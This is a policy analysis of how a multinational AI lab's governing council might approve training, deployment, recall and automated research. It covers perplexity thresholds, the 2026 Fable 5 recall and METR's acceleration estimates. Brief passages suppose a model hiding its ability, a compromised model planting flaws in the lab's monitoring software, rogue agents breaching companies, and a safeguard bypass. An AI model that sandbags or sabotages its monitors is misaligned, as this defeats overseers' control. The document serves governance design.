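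Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its main training and before reinforcement learning. At each point in a text, staff record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

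OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) at GPT-3.5. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. A small change in loss can therefore mean a large change in what models do, so a limit would have to be precise to two decimal places.

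A threshold based on a model's loss (its error in predicting text) would reflect a more efficient training method straight away, unlike a compute threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator, Tenobrus, who finds this measure "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason. Loss is probably also harder for a model to fake than a skills test, because a model that hid its ability would have to predict text worse, and training penalises that at every step.

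Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects it does not capture. He thinks that may be the more dangerous path. His figures support the first point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, as The Rupture Brief reported. The difference came from training done after perplexity is measured.

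Kaplan also noted that each company measures loss on its own code, so the results can't be compared across companies. A multinational lab would largely avoid this problem, because the council only has to compare the lab's models with one another. The council could have inspectors keep a fixed set of test text that the lab never sees, which would also make the results harder to game.

The objection about reinforcement learning applies to a multinational lab as much as to a company, so perplexity should supplement the FLOP count, not replace it. The agreement could require a vote on any run whose forecast loss is clearly below that of every model the council has approved, even if the run stays under 10²⁶ FLOP. This would catch a highly efficient run, and counting the FLOP used in later training would catch heavy reinforcement learning.

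### The plan, the start or the checkpoint

The council could vote on training once a year, before each large run, or partway through a run. An annual vote on the compute plan would add the least work, because governments already vote on the budget every year. The plan could state how many runs above the threshold the director may start, how large each may be, and how much compute goes to everything else. But the vote would come before most of the evidence is available. A team may discover in March that a method is twice as efficient as anyone assumed in December, and the approved run could then produce a more capable model than the council expected.

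If a council votes before each training run starts, staff will have forecasts for that particular model by the time of the vote. With the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the example lab would need two to twelve votes a year, which a council can manage. The main drawback is the 91-day wait after a missed meeting, which is more than twice as long as the trillion-parameter run would take. The lab does not lose all of that time, because researchers can use the chips for experiments, but a competitor may well finish first.

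The council can hold fewer votes by requiring approval only for runs that use more than twice the compute of the largest run it has approved. Growing from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would then take at most four votes, counting the first, however many runs the lab did. But the lab could repeat a run of the same size with much better methods without a new vote, which is another reason to count effective compute.

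The ten governments would have the best evidence if they voted at a checkpoint, because they could test the model. But that is also the worst time for them to deliberate. If a run on all 100,000 chips paused until the next quarterly meeting, and no other work filled the gap, the lab could lose a quarter of its compute for the year. Members who had already paid for most of the run would also be reluctant to stop it.

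A lab can still pause training. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company's managers can order such a pause in an afternoon. The director of a multinational lab should have the same power, and the council should decide beforehand which test results oblige the director to use it.

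For the example lab, the best arrangement is probably an annual vote on the plan that approves each run above 10²⁶ effective FLOP by size and purpose. The director could then start those runs without asking again, unless the forecast had changed materially since the vote. A run outside the plan would need its own approval. Staff would test checkpoints at intervals fixed in the plan, and a result above an agreed capability threshold would pause the run automatically. Experts could clear a false alarm within days, but if they confirmed the result, the run would resume only if the council voted to allow it, at a special meeting if necessary.

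## Deployment inside the lab and to the public

A lab's staff can start using a model as soon as its training run ends, while outsiders may get it months later or never. Governments have argued mostly about release to outsiders, but a founding agreement needs a rule for both internal use and release.

### When testing becomes internal deployment

Three facts separate internal deployment from testing, and anyone can check them in the lab's access records:

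- Number of users: a named team tests a model. If a thousand engineers have it in their code editors, they are using it, even if they also send in comments.
- Access to code and networks: testers can confine a model to a sealed copy of the lab's systems. A deployed model can change the code the lab runs on, or reach the internet.
- Freedom to act: a model can propose each command and wait for a person to approve it, or it can carry out hundreds of commands alone.

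The example lab's agreement could class a model as "in testing" while at most 50 named people use it and it stays in a sealed environment. There it may act without approval, because testers need to see what it does when nobody holds it back. Internal deployment would begin when a 51st person uses the model, when it is first allowed to change the lab's working code or reach an outside network, or when it first acts unsupervised outside the sealed environment. The limit of 50 is arbitrary, and 30 or 100 would do as well, but both the director and a suspicious government can check a fixed limit.

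If every model that acts without supervision needed a council vote, almost every useful model would need one. Suppose 1,000 engineers each have a model that issues 200 commands a day, and a person spends ten seconds approving each command. That takes 556 hours a day, the full working time of about 70 people. Each of them would approve 2,880 commands a day and could hardly check them. Labs will therefore let models act alone quite soon.

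### Harm before release

A model used inside the lab can do damage before any vote on its release. It is often the lab's most capable model, and staff may use it without the safeguards that apply to public users. The weights must be stored on the machines that run the model, so wider use gives thieves more machines to attack. A model with permission to change code could insert a flaw in the lab's monitoring software if an intruder has manipulated it or its training has gone wrong. An employee could use the model to hack a bank, or to gather information for one member government at the expense of the other nine.

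Requiring approval for each internal deployment would still be a mistake. Engineers work with model snapshots, and a lab might give them a new one every two weeks. If the approving body met quarterly, a request would wait about 46 days on average, and three newer snapshots would exist by then. Staff would work with outdated models or, more likely, label deployments as tests to avoid needing approval. Delays could also make the lab less safe, since engineers use models to find flaws in its security.

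The director can cut off a model's internal access within minutes, but cannot retrieve stolen weights and may never find a planted flaw. The council should therefore vote once a year on the conditions for internal use and leave decisions about individual models to the director. The conditions would list the tests a model must pass before anyone outside the test team uses it. They would also list the systems that no model may change unsupervised, such as those that store weights or record what models do. The director would notify the council of each internal deployment and would need a vote only to make an exception to the conditions. Models that do the lab's research need stricter conditions.

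### What the law requires for internal use

California's transparency act (SB 53) goes furthest in regulating how labs use their own models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. They must review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

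New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely copies California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, to protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and to report a serious security breach within five days. The Act has a gap, because its recitals exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

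None of these rules requires a developer to ask permission before internal use. Pressure for more oversight grew in mid-2026 after rogue AI agents breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments". A council notified of each internal deployment would already have that visibility.

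### Hard cases of external deployment

California's law draws a useful boundary for external deployment. Under it, giving a model to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An outside firm that tries to make the model design a virus is testing it, but if the firm also uses the model to write its client reports, the lab has deployed it. In a multinational lab, officials of the member governments should count as third parties too. Otherwise the director could give a model to ten civil services without a vote, because their governments own the lab.

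A limited preview is external deployment, because the chosen companies use the model for their own work. Previews can be large. By June 2026, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through an invitation-only programme (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The council can approve a preview and the general release in one vote, specifying the results the preview must produce before the director opens access to everyone. The approval should cap the number of people with access, since one company may have 100,000 employees, and have an end date.

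Deciding when a new version needs a vote is harder, because labs choose version numbers for marketing. The agreement can reuse the limit on later training and require a vote if the lab has added more than a tenth of the original compute. It should also require one if the new version crosses a capability threshold, however little training it took. Labs often release several sizes of a model together. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes, of which Sol is the most powerful, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). One vote on the most capable model can cover the others if their safeguards are at least as strong.

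A fine-tuned variant is a model that the lab has trained slightly further for a particular use. This will usually take too little compute to reach the limit, yet it can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Variants can also differ only in the filters around them. Wingrove and Metz describe Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a version of its Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. The council should therefore approve a combination of model, safeguards and audience. The director alone could strengthen the safeguards or narrow the audience, but would need a vote to weaken the safeguards or widen the audience.

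Approval rules triggered by training don't cover a new tool added to an existing model, because the weights stay the same. Yet a model that can only describe an attack on a network becomes more dangerous if the lab lets it run commands. Axios reported that GPT-5.6 came with an "ultra" mode that splits work among several sub-agents. If OpenAI had added that mode a month later, the model might have managed tasks that it had failed in every earlier test. Staff should repeat the capability tests with the tool attached, and releasing the tool should require a vote if the model crosses a threshold that it did not cross without the tool.

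Finally, a price cut can increase misuse even if the model stays the same. Suppose one request in ten million gets past the safeguards and gives someone serious help with a crime. At 100 million requests a day, that happens ten times a day. If a price cut multiplies use by ten, it happens 100 times a day. Even so, ten governments should not vote on prices. Instead, each approval should record the level of use assumed in the safety evidence. If use grows to ten times that level, the director should have to show the council's experts that the staff and software monitoring for misuse have kept up.

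### The American reviews of 2026

The United States decided several of these cases in the summer of 2026, before it had rules for them. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and given it to a limited group, warning that its ability to find security flaws made wider distribution too risky. The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models, which would have given the government 90 days for its review. President Trump withdrew the draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American firms in their race with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). He signed a milder version on 2 June.

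Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they can choose together with the government. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners' early access may last, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, so a preview could in principle last indefinitely.

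On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, used the model to obtain information on carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

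The department relied on export-control law, although lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model is an export (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Its letter did not detail the danger. The fullest account, summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), came from David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official also wanted the model to stay locked until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

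Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, for its own models and everyone else's. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, the whole industry would have to stop releasing models. The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was, so they had no quick way to settle the disagreement.

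Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent more cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary coding and basic biology.

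Anthropic also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

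Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios reported that this was the government's first such request before a launch, and a source told it the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. It called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026) but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). After technical tests and more talks, the White House cleared a general launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

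Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to leaked details, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American models whose weights anyone can download (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The exemption is odd if the aim is safety, because nobody can withdraw those models once they are released.

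In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, which large companies had already read (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it made with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

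### Was it a licensing system?

Critics with very different politics thought the administration's steps amounted to licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did and Congress passed no law. Its main concern is favouritism under secret rules, which could allow a president to let his own party's campaign committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the other party's.

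From the free-market side, Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the result is in some ways worse than a formal licence, because a formal regulator has to publish its reasoning and hear appeals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). No licence legally exists, and OpenAI could have refused the request. But the request came about two weeks after the government had forced a rival's best models offline, and it would have been reckless for OpenAI to treat it as optional.

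A better defence is that the models' hacking skills were new and the government could not reasonably wait for Congress to act. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends the choice of hacking as the trigger, because testing whether a model can exploit a flaw gives a fairly objective result. It also argues that the review should be compulsory, since a voluntary one cannot bind a reckless developer.

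These arguments support having a review, but they do not justify hiding its criteria. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published questions and attackers might learn something from them. The reviewer can still publish the topics the tests cover and the score needed to pass.

### Rules for refusing and recalling a model

A council should therefore publish its criteria before the first request arrives. They should be absolute, such as "breaks into the standard test network in more than a fifth of attempts", rather than relative, such as "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected developers and the White House to disagree about what that phrase covers, and its meaning also shifts with every competitor's release. The criteria for safeguards need numbers too. No developer can currently meet a standard of "no jailbreaks", but a council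 can ask how many hours skilled testers need to find a bypass, how much the bypass unlocks, and how quickly the lab notices.

If the council refuses a release, it should state in writing which criterion the model failed, on what evidence, and what change would be enough for approval. Anthropic had to find this out in private negotiations. Written reasons would also make it more awkward for a government to vote against a release over an unrelated dispute. If the evidence is classified, a few cleared members of the lab's staff should see it, since they have to fix the problem.

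The founders also need to prevent any one member from bypassing the council. The American order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that the department then used a different law to shut down two models before the tests could have started. An order against foreign nationals would do far more damage at a multinational lab, where most of the staff are foreigners in the host country. The host government should promise in the founding agreement to use the council's procedure first, and to inform the other members at once if it ever believes that its own law requires it to bypass that procedure.

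Recall needs a separate rule because it has to be fast. The director of the example lab should be able to withdraw any model at any time. Any three governments, or a panel of experts appointed by the council, should be able to order a suspension for up to 14 days. If one government could order a suspension alone, it could threaten to do so in every other dispute, but finding seven votes might take too long in an emergency. Whoever orders the suspension would have to show the director the evidence immediately and choose the narrowest measure that works. Often that will mean blocking one type of request, switching off a tool or limiting access to verified users, while the rest of the service keeps running. The suspension would lapse after 14 days unless the council confirmed it at a special meeting.

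The agreement also has to define how serious a fault must be to warrant a recall. Anthropic's argument suggests asking whether the bypass gives attackers anything they could not get from other public models. This is sensible, since a recall achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every lab relied on this test, each risky release would make the next one easier to justify. The council could limit this effect by comparing the model with those that were public on a fixed date, which it would move forward only by a vote.

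A recall does harm even when it is justified. An article in Lawfare argues that the Fable ban damaged foreign trust in American AI and that the damage will be hard to repair. The Japanese lab Sakana soon advertised a model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Customers can plan for a recall if they know the rule beforehand and the lab keeps an older model ready to take over. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the ban, which must have reduced the harm.

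### Every release, or the first at a new level

The council could vote on every external deployment or only on the first at each new level of capability. The second option resembles aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives a type certificate to an aircraft design and a production certificate to a manufacturer that builds duplicates of it, as Mark and Scher (2025) describe in *Governing AI R&D*. Inspectors do not repeat the whole design review for each aircraft. But aircraft of one type are meant to be identical, whereas a new version of a model can behave differently from the last one in unplanned ways. The lab can use this approach only if it tests each version to show that it still belongs to the approved type.

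Voting on every release avoids arguments about what a "level" is and lets the governments see changes that a capability score would miss, such as weaker safeguards. But a lab may release something every month, and each release would wait about 46 days on average for a vote. A fix for a faulty safeguard would wait as long as a new model unless the agreement exempted it. The council would also spend most of its time on small changes.

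If the council votes only on new levels, it has to measure them from the last model it approved, not the last one the lab released. Suppose the approved model breaks into the test network in 40% of attempts, and a rise of more than ten percentage points requires a vote. The director could then release versions that score 45% and 49% without a vote, but a version that scores 51% would need one. If each version were compared with the one before it, the lab could go from 40% to 90% in steps of ten points without a vote.

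For most labs the second approach is better, with two votes added from the hard cases: one when the lab weakens safeguards and one when it opens a model to a wider audience than the council approved. If Anthropic had been a multinational lab under these rules, its council would have voted on Mythos in April because it was the first model at a new level. The council would have voted again in June, when Fable 5 brought the same underlying abilities to the public, and could have examined the safeguards before hundreds of millions of people had access. It might still have missed the bypass that Amazon found, since thousands of hours of testing had not revealed it, so even a careful vote would not remove the need for the recall rule.

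## Letting AI systems do the lab's research

Annual conditions may be enough for most internal uses of a model, but AI research is different because it produces the next model. Models already write training code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. New models may arrive faster and faster if each is better at this work than the last. For example, if a lab needs 12 months for the first generation and each generation cuts the time to the next by a third, four generations take 29 months instead of 48. The fourth takes less than four months, only slightly longer than the time between meetings of a quarterly council.

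The real feedback may be weaker, because experiments need chips as well as ideas and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. But governments have to write the founding agreement before anyone knows how strong the feedback will be.

### Four stages of automation

- Assistance: a researcher asks a model for code or advice and decides what to do with each answer.
- Delegated tasks: a researcher sets a task with a clear end, such as repeating an experiment with different data. The model works alone for minutes or hours, and the researcher checks the result.
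- AI-run projects: people set a goal, such as making training a tenth cheaper. Models design the experiments, run them for weeks, drop the failures and report what worked.
- AI-chosen programme: models decide which goals to pursue and how many chips each one gets. People read the plan and can object.

A government could not recognise the move from assistance to delegated tasks, because the same engineers use the same model in the same code editor and only wait longer before they look at its work. AI-run projects leave better evidence, because someone has to let a model use up to a set number of chips without further approval. For an AI-chosen programme, someone also has to let a model divide chips between projects. Both permissions are settings in the software that assigns jobs to chips, so an inspector can look them up.

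### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far automation has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

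METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic shared the scores of unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them, so METR could track progress before models launched. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. After weighing these results alongside evidence they could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers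 well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and may not hold for more open-ended work.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

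Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up, but they have to rely largely on METR's word about AI's role in the speedup. A multinational lab's agreement should give the council's inspectors the full evidence and let the council decide what to publish.

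A doubling of progress probably requires a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, then:

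improvement in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

Tripling the pace of progress in methods therefore requires a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. These figures are very uncertain, but they mean that a council that waited for the pace of progress to double might act long after the lab's work had changed.

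Anthropic seems to be somewhere between delegated tasks and AI-run projects. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, which predicts that Anthropic's Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Extrapolations like this often fail, but EFAI is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, so its founders may face the question in their first months.

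### Company thresholds and the Beijing statement

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. It did so in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its new Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The judgments are compatible because the earlier one concerned only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerned where the company's research is heading.

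Under Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), either of two developments would meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic reworded an earlier version because it was ambiguous about whether "doubling" meant the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. On Cotra's figures, researchers' productivity would double long before progress did.

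Including expected progress makes sense because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. In August, Anthropic publicly put its acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by that date. The estimates are too uncertain to establish whether the acceleration was below a factor of two.

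A forecast gives earlier warning, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's because the company has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. If a founding agreement relies on forecasts, it should require the director to give the council every forecast and its assumptions, even when the forecast is below the threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

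| Company | Pace of progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | All its research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | An AI agent better than human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Any team at Google that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

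OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At "Critical", OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's commitment is weaker. When the company reaches its threshold, it must pursue the relevant goals in its own public roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One goal is to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. None of the three companies has to ask a government for permission.

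The statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 goes further. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The principle is clear, but it has two problems as a trigger for approval. Labs start new copies of a model all day to serve more users, so a vote on each copy is impossible. Any human's approval is also enough, so one engineer could satisfy the rule by approving a year of AI-run projects. The founding agreement has to specify whose approval counts, and for what.

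### Why a fixed review period gets longer

If a lab doubles its pace, the 90 days between council meetings cover as much progress as 180 days did before. The council would have to meet every 45 days to see each change as early as before. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds, including both ends of METR's range (1.3 and 3 times) and OpenAI's "Critical" pace (5 times).

| Pace compared with before | Earlier progress that fits into 90 days | Days between meetings to keep up |
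|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 117 days | 69 |
| 2 times | 180 days | 45 |
| 3 times | 270 days | 30 |
| 5 times | 450 days | 18 |
| 30 times | 2,700 days, or 7.4 years | 3 |

Hastings-Woodhouse, the source of the 30-fold case, warns that it could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review, so a lab with ten full-time reviewers would need at least 300. AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but they might have the same blind spots as the models they check.

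The pace of research can also change between meetings. If it rises steadily from two to four times the old rate over 90 days, the lab makes progress that would once have taken 270 days, when the council had expected 180. No realistic meeting schedule can solve this, so the council has to set limits that apply between meetings.

### Possible triggers for a vote

To measure the share of research compute that AI directs, a lab can calculate what fraction of its research chip-hours went to experiments that no person approved individually. Anthropic already reports a related figure, the extent to which AI performs its AI research. A director could lower the share by having someone approve experiments a thousand at a time. The measure would also include ordinary work, because labs have long used simple programs that try hundreds of settings and keep the best. It should therefore exclude searches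 whose range a person fixed in advance. Even then, a rise from 19% to 21% gives a council nothing definite to decide, so the share works better in the director's quarterly report.

The length of unsupervised work, meaning the time between one human check and the next, is just as easy to log. But one copy of a model that works for a week does 168 hours of work, while a thousand copies that each work for an hour do 1,000, and a one-week limit would cover only the single copy. The lab could also avoid the limit by having someone press "continue" every evening. Yet the limit would apply to a harmless model that watches a month-long training run and restarts it when a chip fails. Drafters could improve the measure by adding up the hours of all copies and counting only checks in which a person reads the work.

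A measured speed-up is closest to what governments fear, but it is the hardest to establish. The available methods give very different answers, partly because they measure different things:

- Staff estimates: in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.
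- Amount of code: in a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code would mean. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard economic model gives a researcher speed-up of √8, or 2.8 times, before counting any help with other tasks.
- Controlled experiments: researchers compare developers who have AI with developers who do not. METR's attempt gave an unreliable result because more and more developers refused to work without AI, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.
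- Benchmark trends: METR's estimate of about two comes from these, and so does its range of 1.1 to 2.9.

A new lab also has no earlier pace of progress to compare with. Its first models will probably improve quickly as it catches up with others, so the trigger would apply to a lab that had just hired good people. Later, the director could choose an unusually fast period as the baseline to make the speed-up look smaller. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A measured speed-up is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it shouldn't be the only trigger.

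The most workable rule would require government approval before a lab removes human review from changes to training. Labs can configure their software so that nobody can change the training code, data or rewards until a named person approves. An inspector can check that setting, and switching it off is a definite act. The rule should cover only models that the lab intends to use or release, and should exempt automatic work such as reformatting code or restoring a saved version after a crash.

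Even with the setting on, the lab could make the review meaningless by giving reviewers too many changes to check. Suppose a reviewer checks 30 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 16 minutes. If AI multiplies the number of changes by eight and the lab hires no more reviewers, each change gets two minutes. The agreement should cap the number of changes each reviewer checks per day. Inspectors can also plant faults in the code and count how many the reviewers find.

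The example lab should need a vote to remove this review, or to let models use more than 100,000 chip-hours on a project without a person's sign-off. That limit equals 1,000 chips running for about four days. It is high enough to exclude delegated tasks, but low enough to cover most projects that could change how the lab trains its models. Related projects should share one limit, so that the director can't avoid a vote by splitting a large project into ten small ones.

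### Approving a programme

The council cannot vote on every task that researchers delegate to AI systems. If 1,000 researchers each delegate ten tasks a day, it would receive 10,000 requests a day. The council can instead approve a programme with limits on compute, duration and authority. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar proposal, in which a board of experts would approve a plan that sets red lines on how much authority AI systems may have and lists the safety research that automated researchers should do.

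The example lab's first programme might allow AI systems to run projects on safety and cheaper training, using a total of 20 million chip-hours, or 2.3% of the lab's yearly supply. With the same cautious estimate of chip speed as for training runs, that is 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the amount at which a single training run would need a vote. A quarter of the chip-hours could be reserved for safety research. No model would be allowed to change the software that monitors it or extend its own permissions.

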